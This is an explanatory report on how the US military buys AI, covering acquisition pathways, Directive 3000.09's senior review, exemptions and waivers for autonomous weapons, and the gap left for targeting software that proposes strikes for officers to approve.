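# Procurement and acquisition rules as a lever for the safety of military AI

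## How does a military buy AI, and where in the process can safety be required?

Military acquisition is how armed forces decide what equipment they need, then develop, buy, test, field and maintain it. Procurement is the buying part. Armed forces buy most of their artificial intelligence (AI) from companies, so acquisition rules determine what officials may buy, which tests a product must pass and who approves its use. Those rules deal largely with cost, delay and performance. They can also promote safety, which here means that a system does what its commanders intend, fails rarely and with limited harm, and stops when ordered to.

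The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, runs the largest such process. Its portfolio for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026 comes to $13.4 billion. That is about a fifth the size of its whole budget for information technology, as Lugo and Davis (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, note in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

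### One drone, from need to update

Suppose the US Army wants a small armed drone that can find enemy tanks. A company trains software on thousands of labelled photographs to draw a box around anything in the drone's video that looks like a tank. A real drone of this kind would go through roughly the following steps.

Commanders in the field start the process when they report that their units keep losing track of enemy tanks under tree cover. Senior Army officers decide whether that gap deserves a programme. It is easiest to narrow the drone's job at this stage, before anyone has written code. The stated need can limit the drone to vehicles in open country and rule out towns.

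The programme manager, the official who runs the project, then works with engineers and future users to turn the need into requirements precise enough to test. "Recognises tanks" is too vague, but a tester can check whether the drone "marks a civilian lorry as a tank no more than once in a thousand sightings, in daylight, at two kilometres". Requirements can also fix what the drone does when it loses its radio link, and how quickly an operator can call off an attack. Programme managers must already decide, after consulting a representative of the users, which environmental, safety and occupational health risks to remove or reduce and which to accept, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff.

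Congress supplies the money, and it sets policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Lawmakers can hold back part of a programme's funds until they receive a test report. They can also pay for things a hurried programme might drop, such as a set of test photographs the company has never seen.

A contracting officer, an official with legal power to bind the government, signs the contract. If the Army will later want to test every new version, see records of the training data or be told promptly about faults, it has to secure those rights in the contract. The type of agreement also matters because some types are exempt from most federal procurement regulations.

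Developmental testing takes place during design and checks whether the drone meets its technical specification, a process called verification. Engineers from the company and the programme office might fly the drone over a range dotted with tanks, lorries and decoys and count its errors. The Pentagon has had a guidebook on developmental testing for AI-enabled systems since February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The programme's decision authority, the official who approves each move to the next stage, can hold the drone back until it reaches a set score.

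Operational testing checks whether the drone works in combat by having ordinary soldiers use it in realistic conditions. It is the main form of validation, which means checking that a system serves its intended use. A drone can meet every specification and still fail here, for instance because tired operators approve every box the software draws. Each service has its own operational testers, and Congress created an Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), to oversee this work independently of the programmes under test. The safety requirement at this stage is an honest report from people who do not depend on the drone's success, delivered in time for someone to act on it.

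Fielding means handing the drone to units for real use. In the Army this requires a materiel release, a decision based on standards of safety, suitability and supportability. In July 2026 the Army moved that decision to its portfolio acquisition executives, who each run a group of related programmes (Edwards 2026, *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*). The Army says it is keeping the standards. But these executives also answer for the results of their portfolios, as the newsletter article *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* explains, so the official under pressure to deliver the drone now also declares it fit to issue. If the drone can select and engage targets by itself, it may also need a senior review under DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In that review, three top officials must approve the drone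 before formal development and again before fielding.

The software keeps changing after the weapon is fielded. For example, if the enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of netting, the software recognises them less reliably, and the company retrains it on new pictures. The weapon then behaves differently, even though the airframe is the same. Someone, most naturally the programme manager together with the users, has to decide whether the new version needs new tests. The Army could require every version to pass a fixed set of tests before release, and require the company to keep the old version ready to restore.

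### The pathways, and why AI fits them badly

Drones and aircraft carriers go through these steps at different paces and with different paperwork. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), known to officials as Instruction 5000.02, set up six official routes, called pathways. One covers business systems, one covers services, and the other four matter most for military AI.

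Militaries buy large, costly and long-lived equipment, such as ships, aircraft and missiles, through major capability acquisition. A senior official reviews the programme at a series of milestones and can stop it at any of them. This route is the slowest and has the most formal checks.

The middle tier is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and it suits fairly mature technology. Programmes on it have about five years to produce a working prototype or finish fielding, and they skip much of the paperwork of a major programme.

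Urgent capability acquisition is meant to field equipment in under two years to meet a need that has come up in a current or expected conflict. Commanders who use it accept that they will know less about the equipment when it arrives.

The software pathway has two phases. During planning, a programme writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. During execution, developers release a first usable version and then improve it in short cycles, with users involved throughout. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the whole department to use this pathway, as Albon (2025) reported in *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo*. AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use* quotes the order as making this the "preferred pathway" for the software components of weapon programmes too.

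Programmes can combine routes, so the Army might buy the drone's airframe on the middle tier and its recognition software on the software pathway. The programme manager proposes the strategy and the decision authority approves it. Under a practice called "tailoring in", the manager also proposes which documents the programme will produce, and in what form, from those that regulations call for. No one may waive a statutory requirement unless a statute allows it, according to the Defense Acquisition University guide. A safety check that exists only in Pentagon regulation or guidance is therefore easier to leave out than one in law.

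The hardware routes suit products that change little after testing, but the drone's software will change considerably. The software pathway expects frequent change, so it suits AI better. Even so, a trained model, unlike a conventional program, can get worse without anyone editing it, because conditions in the world no longer match its training data.

Lugo and Davis tested how well the software pathway's rules cover this. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase on paper. One was a targeting aid that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. It served as a control, because a gap in the rules that appeared in both cases would not be specific to AI. At each point they judged whether the official documents gave a programme office explicit, partial or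 no guidance. The documents consistently covered general cybersecurity and modular delivery. They gave little or no guidance on governing training data, tracing a model's versions, deciding when to retrain, or responding when performance drifts.

Data rights are one of the areas the rules cover only partly. The rules direct an office to protect its data and negotiate rights to it, but they set no programme-level standard for where the data came from or how well people labelled it. In the drone's case, the Army could own every photograph and still not know whether the labels were right.

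This analysis covered only documents in force in November 2025, and programme offices may do better or worse in practice than those documents suggest. On 8 September 2026 the Pentagon issued a new software instruction, the Department of War's *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), which has a section headed "Verifiable Assurance as a Condition for Operation". The trade site ExecutiveGov reported that the instruction also requires contracts to secure enough data rights for the military to maintain and modify software later. The new instruction may close part of the gap. However, the core instruction for the software pathway was still dated October 2020 in the Department of War's official list of rules, *DoW Issuances*, in early September 2026.

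Several names changed during 2026, and older documents use the old ones. Instruction 5000.02 was changed for the second time on 8 April and now has the prefix DoWI, for Department of War, while the instructions for the four pathways above keep the prefix DoDI. A Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS, the old system for setting requirements, on 15 January. The Air Force's programme executive officers became portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*. That change is part of the Warfighting Acquisition System, a wider reform to speed up acquisition. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Soldier Systems (2026) reported.

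### Three kinds of military AI

The pathways sort programmes by size, urgency and type of product. The rules on safety depend more on what the AI does.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that circles an area, finds a tank and fires with no one approving the shot is an autonomous weapon system, and Directive 3000.09 applies to it. The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

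A decision-support system analyses data or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. The same recognition software becomes decision support if it runs on a computer in a headquarters instead of on the drone and sends an officer a list of suspected tanks. If the officer trusts the list, an error in the software can kill the same people as it would on the drone. But the senior review is for weapons, so it does not cover the software when it is used as decision support.

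Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the military usually buys them from commercial laboratories. The same model might summarise intelligence reports and draft supply plans, so no one can write a specification for it as tight as the drone's. Lugo and Davis observe that generative AI increasingly reaches the Pentagon through licences and large commercial platforms, while AI on board mission systems still looks more like a traditional programme, with an office responsible for integrating, verifying and upgrading it. With a licence, the buyer mostly chooses among existing products. A frontier model can also be part of a decision-support system, and then both sets of problems apply.

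### What buying can do that a legal review cannot

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a legal weapons review. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

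In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German army, argues that states neglect another lever, procurement. An AI system's training data, software architecture, tests and means of human supervision heavily affect whether an army can use it lawfully. Engineers settle these things early, and changing them later is hard and expensive. A buyer can specify what a weapon should be like before the engineers begin, whereas a review judges whether the military may use it.

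An Article 36 review and a tender (the invitation to companies to bid) differ more in the kind of result they produce than in timing, since Article 36 also covers study and development. A review ends in a legal judgement, perhaps with conditions, while a tender can set a required error rate and give extra points to a firm that beats it.

Allenhöfer would structure tenders this way. To be considered, a product would have to meet verifiable criteria for compliance with the law of war. Bids would then earn points for explainability, traceability, robustness and ease of audit. The contract would bind the manufacturer for the life of the system. Whenever an update changed the system beyond a certain threshold, the state would review it again, and the manufacturer would have to cooperate and make any required changes. If several large buyers adopted similar criteria, manufacturers would have reason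 to meet them in all their products, including those sold to states that don't require them.

Allenhöfer, who works for a supplier, bases all of this on reasoning about incentives, and the article describes no tender that changed a design. Allenhöfer also accepts that binding regulation is still necessary and that much depends on how companies are organised internally. The case for procurement as a lever depends on three premises, which the article mostly leaves unstated.

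To require safety, the buyer must have bargaining power. A firm that makes armed drones has few customers other than governments, so it will usually build what they ask for. A laboratory that sells its model to the public and to businesses can more easily refuse. The buyer must also use its bargaining power for safety rather than other priorities. Allenhöfer warns that companies that invest in responsible design may lose business when buyers look mainly at cost, delivery dates and technical performance.

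The buyer must also be able to specify what it wants. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, but it sets no acceptable error rate for a drone's software. A programme office therefore has to choose one and state the conditions under which it applies. The gaps Lugo and Davis found suggest that such offices get little help with this, at least for training data and for models that change.

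Finally, the buyer must be able to check what it gets. For the drone, that means enough test flights, in enough kinds of weather and terrain, to show whether the software confuses a lorry with a tank less than once in a thousand times. After each retraining, the buyer must be able to repeat enough of those flights to know whether the figure still holds.

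## What does Directive 3000.09 require before an autonomous weapon is built and fielded?

Directive 3000.09 sets out what Pentagon programme offices must demand of weapons that choose their own targets, and which officials must check the result. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version on 25 January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the armed services and every other part of the department, and covers a weapon from design to use in combat. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. In mid-October two former Pentagon officials, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, were still citing the 2023 text in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

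The directive's purpose is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage. Possible causes include coding errors, jamming, decoys and human mistakes. Any weapon that can fire carries some risk of an unintended engagement, so officials have to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

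### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive classifies weapons by whether software or an operator selects the target. Autonomous weapons use software to select targets. Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual targets or "specific target groups", but the weapon may do many other tasks unaided, such as tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering itself to the target.

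The 2012 version did not define "specific target group", and *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a line-by-line commentary, describes considerable confusion over the term. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. A drone that an operator sends against the tank column at a certain crossroads is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text.

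The directive's definitions do not always settle whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, a person has chosen the group but software is choosing the targets, so the weapon could fall into either category.

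Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on both what it can do and how the military intends to use it. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select targets alone, and as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only on targets an operator has selected. Anduril, a US arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Commanders may not later let such a weapon choose its own targets without the approval that an autonomous weapon needs. If the military intends from the start to use both modes, the weapon needs the review.

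### Why a human need not approve each shot

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government white paper that calls the word "a flexible term". According to the white paper, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

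The Congressional Research Service explains the human judgment required by the directive as involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The requirement cannot mean that a human must approve every shot, though people often read it that way, because the directive defines autonomous weapons as those that attack without further human action and then sets out how officials may approve them.

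Suppose an officer knows from reconnaissance that the only vehicles in a valley are enemy tanks. The officer sends a drone there for 20 minutes to attack tanks, and the drone's software chooses which ones. The officer has exercised judgment over the use of force, and reviewers might well find that level of judgment appropriate, though they might not if farmers drove through the valley every morning.

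The directive does not limit the military to semi-autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials have blurred this point. In June 2026 a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). "In the loop" usually refers to semi-autonomous weapons.

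### What designers must build in

The directive's design requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of the acquisition pathway or whether a weapon needs a senior review. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. For the tank-hunting drone, that means an enemy who puts out decoys or covers tanks with a new kind of netting.

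The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone cannot get that input, so in practice it must be able to break off by itself. Scharre reads this requirement as ruling out any autonomous weapon that is unlimited in time and geography. However, the directive sets no maximum, so a commander could in principle choose a long period and a large area.

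Weapons must be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. Designers must include safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. The technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre points out that deep neural networks, which most modern image recognition relies on, often do badly on transparency and explainability. A company can make the system auditable by keeping records of the drone's training photographs and logging everything the software marks as a tank, but it is much harder to explain why the software mistook a particular lorry for a tank.

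The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. They must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, show the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Where a weapon uses AI, it must also comply with the DoD AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. There are five:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using the AI.
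- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

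The requirement for well-defined uses is much easier to meet for the narrow recognition software on a drone than for a general-purpose model. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue in a Council on Foreign Relations article that it is not yet clear what large language models would add to weapons, and that using them would greatly increase the testing needed.

### The senior review, step by step

The service that wants the weapon first decides whether the weapon needs a senior review. If the service decides that an exemption applies, it should record that decision before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre likens this to a box that programmes must now tick, since the acquisition process under the 2012 version never required anyone to ask whether a review was needed. A service that is unsure can consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created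 to support the reviewers. The group includes representatives of the Pentagon's lawyers and its operational test office, but it does not make the decision.

A service that needs approval sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

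Formal development begins at Milestone B in a major programme, and in other programmes after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the directive came out, told reporters that the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase. According to the trade site Breaking Defense, that phase includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Engineers can therefore build and fly an experimental autonomous weapon before any of the three officials has to approve it. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, so the Army would still need a review before sending a drone into combat, even if it called the drone a prototype.

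Section 4 of the directive lists what the officials must verify at each stage:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned use | Demonstrations show that people can exercise it with the actual weapon, controls, doctrine and training |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the commander's limits; otherwise the weapon breaks off or asks | No separate item |
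| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
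| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear and include a way to deactivate functions |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

The officials judge a design and a set of plans before development, and should have test results by the time they decide on fielding. The list of requirements for fielding does not repeat the checks on time, area and non-targets, but the general duty to test whether the weapon stays within its limits still applies.

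None of these items has a pass mark, so a programme office would have to propose a figure, such as one civilian lorry misidentified as a tank in a thousand sightings, and persuade the reviewers that it was good enough. The directive contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it puts the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in charge of work to establish them. Scharre expected these thresholds to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

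### The four exemptions

Some weapons go through ordinary acquisition procedures instead of the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, provided the military does not intend them to have an autonomous mode.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exempt weapons may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. The 2023 version extended the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon can be far from the base it protects. Scharre notes that the old rule required people to be present, so they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

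Another exemption, added in 2023, covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The attack does not have to be fast or massive for the exemption to apply. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". For example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence and use it against enemy tanks if it wandered near them. The tanks would count as materiel targets even with people inside. The objection is a strong one, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as protecting the drone.

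The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

### Updates and waivers

An approval covers a particular weapon for a particular use. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough from the original's to fall outside what the officials approved. Scharre calls this addition to the directive "particularly consequential", since the 2012 directive did not spell out when a changed weapon needed another review.

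Much depends on how officials read "substantially differ". If engineers retrain the drone's software to recognise tanks under new netting, they change the algorithm in response to a countermeasure, but the new version might still do what the officials approved, only better. The directive sets no criterion, such as a given change in error rate, for when retraining becomes substantial. It does require appropriate testing after any change to make sure critical safety features still work.

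The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may request a waiver. The wording of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) implied that all the approving officials had to request it together. Neither version defines urgency or sets an end date for a waiver.

Unlike the 2012 waiver clause, the 2023 clause does not explicitly preserve the legal review. But a separate paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers review every weapon they intend to acquire or modify, and the waiver clause does not cover that paragraph or the section on testing. As written, the directive therefore lets an urgently needed weapon skip review by the three officials, but not legal review or testing. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

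### Four weapons in the flowchart

The directive includes a one-page flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The programme office first checks whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or whether the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. If either is true, the programme goes ahead under ordinary acquisition rules. Otherwise the office checks the other three exemptions in turn. If none applies, the weapon goes to senior review, and nobody may develop or field it without approval.

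Since the 1980s, the US Navy has had rapid-fire guns to protect crewed warships from missiles. A new gun of this type would pick its own targets, so it would not be semi-autonomous. It would still qualify for the exemption for supervised defence, because a sailor could stop it, its targets would be missiles, the ship would have a crew and an attack would leave only seconds to respond. On an uncrewed vessel, the gun would qualify under the exemption for protecting such vessels. No exemption would apply if the Navy wanted the gun to pick out people as targets.

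A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen radar station steers itself, but a person selected the target, so it is semi-autonomous and passes at the first question. The same is true of some missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Their crews have to use tactics that make it likely that the seeker, the missile's sensor, will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. Much of the safety of such a missile comes from these tactics, because a missile launched at the wrong place or time might home in on a similar object.

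A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and dives into a target when it finds one. Suppose the Army wants one that attacks any enemy tank it recognises. "Any enemy tank" is a type of target and not a specific group, so the munition is autonomous. It is used offensively and with lethal force, so no exemption applies and it needs both approvals. If an operator had to confirm each target, the munition would be semi-autonomous and need neither approval. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

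Suppose the three officials approve the autonomous munition, and two years later an update lets it also attack supply lorries, which look much like the lorries civilians drive. If the approval covered only tanks, the update should fall outside it and need a new review before development and another before fielding. An update that added a newly discovered model of enemy tank might fit within the old approval. An approval for "military vehicles" could cover both updates. The officials can therefore keep more control over later updates by approving a narrow list of targets.

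### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Officials said in the Pentagon's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), that the core of the directive was unchanged. They attributed the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment. Horowitz told reporters that the update was due because the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

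The revision tightened the 2012 rules by limiting attacks by area as well as time, adding risk to non-targets to the list of things reviewers must check, and adding the AI principles, which did not exist in 2012. It also loosened the rules by widening the exemptions for defensive weapons, making waivers easier to request, and changing the testing standard. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as intended, whereas in 2012 it had to "ensure" this. Scharre calls the new wording softer, but it is also more realistic because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat.

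In a less noticed change, the 2023 version dropped the 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed not to select new targets if they lose contact with the operator. A weapon intended to select targets after losing contact would still need a senior review, because that is an autonomous mode. The old requirement also made designers guard against a weapon doing so by accident. That risk now falls under the general duty to minimise failures.

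### Is the directive adequate?

The campaign group Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Its main objection is that the directive bans nothing. Together with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it wants states to prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows the US military to have both kinds if senior officials approve, and in urgent cases the military can skip the review. Human Rights Watch also complains that the directive still doesn't define "appropriate levels" of human judgment or make clear who decides what is appropriate.

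Human Rights Watch also criticizes a change in how the directive defines an unintended engagement. The 2012 version defined it as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that were not the intended targets, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out harm that civilians suffer when a weapon hits its intended target, for example through damage to infrastructure. A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that the aim was to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, since both versions also count unacceptable collateral damage.

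The main objection to the directive is that it permits the development of autonomous weapons. Officials agree that it does, and they meant to permit such weapons under safeguards. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and stressed that it requires two reviews. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and that it facilitates US development of autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought that clearer procedures would give commanders and project managers a green light.

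The US government and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether some autonomous weapons should be banned. The government argued in another 2018 white paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is right for a given weapon, banning it would lead to more deaths. Human Rights Watch's case rests only partly on accuracy, because it thinks some of these weapons cross moral lines however well they work. The directive requires the right things on the narrower question of whether a weapon does what its commanders intend and stops when ordered to. Its weakness is that officials judge this by undefined standards and out of public view.

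Very little is known about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense observed that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

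## Which military AI falls outside the directive?

Many military uses of AI never reach the question of senior review, because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to them. The opening section of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
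- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions matter little, because an unguided shell has no software that could choose a target, and an operator steers a wire-guided missile all the way. The exclusion of mines is odder, since a mine goes off without any further human decision. Other rules cover mines, but the exclusion applies even to a mine whose sensors can distinguish a tank from a lorry. The directive also excludes a program that spreads through an enemy network and selects which machines to disable, however autonomous it is.

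The directive also binds only the Pentagon. It does not apply to the CIA, and in 2023 the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out.

For AI, the exclusion of systems that are not weapon systems matters most. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long described one as a weapon together with the equipment, people and services needed to use it. On a generous reading, that takes in a computer that picks targets for a missile battery. On a narrow reading, it stops at the missile and its launcher. The same tank-recognition software can therefore face very different rules depending on where it runs:

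| Where the software runs | Directive's design and testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| On a drone that attacks any tank it finds | Apply | Required |
| On an armed drone whose operator selects each target | Apply | Not required |
| On an unarmed scout drone that reports tanks to an artillery battery | Do not apply | Not required |
| On a headquarters computer that lists suspected tanks | Apply only if the computer counts as part of a weapon system | Not required if an officer selects each target |

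On the narrow reading, an entire attack can fall outside the directive. A scout drone finds a vehicle, software at headquarters ranks it as an urgent target, an officer approves the strike, and a howitzer fires on it. The drone is unarmed, the software is not a weapon system, and the shells are unguided.

### A thousand targets in a day

Suppose that software in a headquarters combines drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals into a ranked list of 1,000 proposed targets. Five officers must approve or reject them all. If each officer works ten hours, they have three minutes per target. A list of that length is realistic, since Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, according to NOTUS.

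In three minutes, an officer can look at a picture, read the label and check the location against a list of protected sites, but can't wait for a drone to take another look. If 30 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and the officers catch 20 of them, ten mistaken strikes go ahead. If the commander wants all 1,000 proposals reviewed within 100 minutes, each target gets 30 seconds. If the officers then catch only ten of the errors, 20 mistaken strikes go ahead. These error rates are invented, but officers with less time will usually catch fewer mistakes.

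The extra mistakes don't change the classification. An operator selected every target in both cases, so the weapons used in the strikes are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. A drone that selects tanks by itself in an empty valley would need the review, even if it made a mistake only once in a thousand attacks.

The "semi-autonomous" label guarantees that a person chose each target or group of targets, could have refused, and can answer for the choice afterwards. The weapon is also not meant to search for other targets. But the directive does not set a minimum time for each decision or a minimum amount of evidence that the officer must see.

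The directive's design, testing and training duties apply to the list-making software only if it counts as part of a weapon system. In that case, a strict reader could also argue that 30 seconds is too little time for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

More time does not help with every kind of error. An officer who checks a proposal against the same database the software used will not notice that the database is wrong. Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was marked as a military facility in data that was reportedly outdated. NOTUS does not report that software proposed the school as a target, but a human reviewer could approve a target because of the same wrong label.

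Targeting software may make fewer mistakes than officers compiling a target list by hand to the same deadline. But the directive does not require any senior official to find out whether it does before a headquarters starts using the software's list.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and analysts disagreed about what to do with its definitions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon system. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the term cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

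Bondar and Mande mainly argue that the directive already defines autonomy by function, as the ability to select and engage targets. Officials nonetheless look for autonomy in the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Bondar and Mande expect that the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones will soon make these decisions without a human. A definition that covered only the drone or missile would then exempt the software that makes the decision to kill.

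Bondar and Mande point to the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine coordinates its drones through battlefield software called Delta, which volunteers created in 2016 as a digital map. The nearest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record (an established acquisition programme) and in effect the core of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces.

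Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, want the military to start experimenting with autonomous systems now, in its own exercises, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. Their wider definition is meant to bring the software under the rules so that testing and accountability grow along with it, not to slow autonomy down.

But Bondar and Mande's definition would not cover the officers' list of 1,000 targets. It still applies only without "further intervention by a human operator", and in that headquarters an operator approves every strike. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader than their definition and would include the list. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions, and only the broader one would close the current gap.

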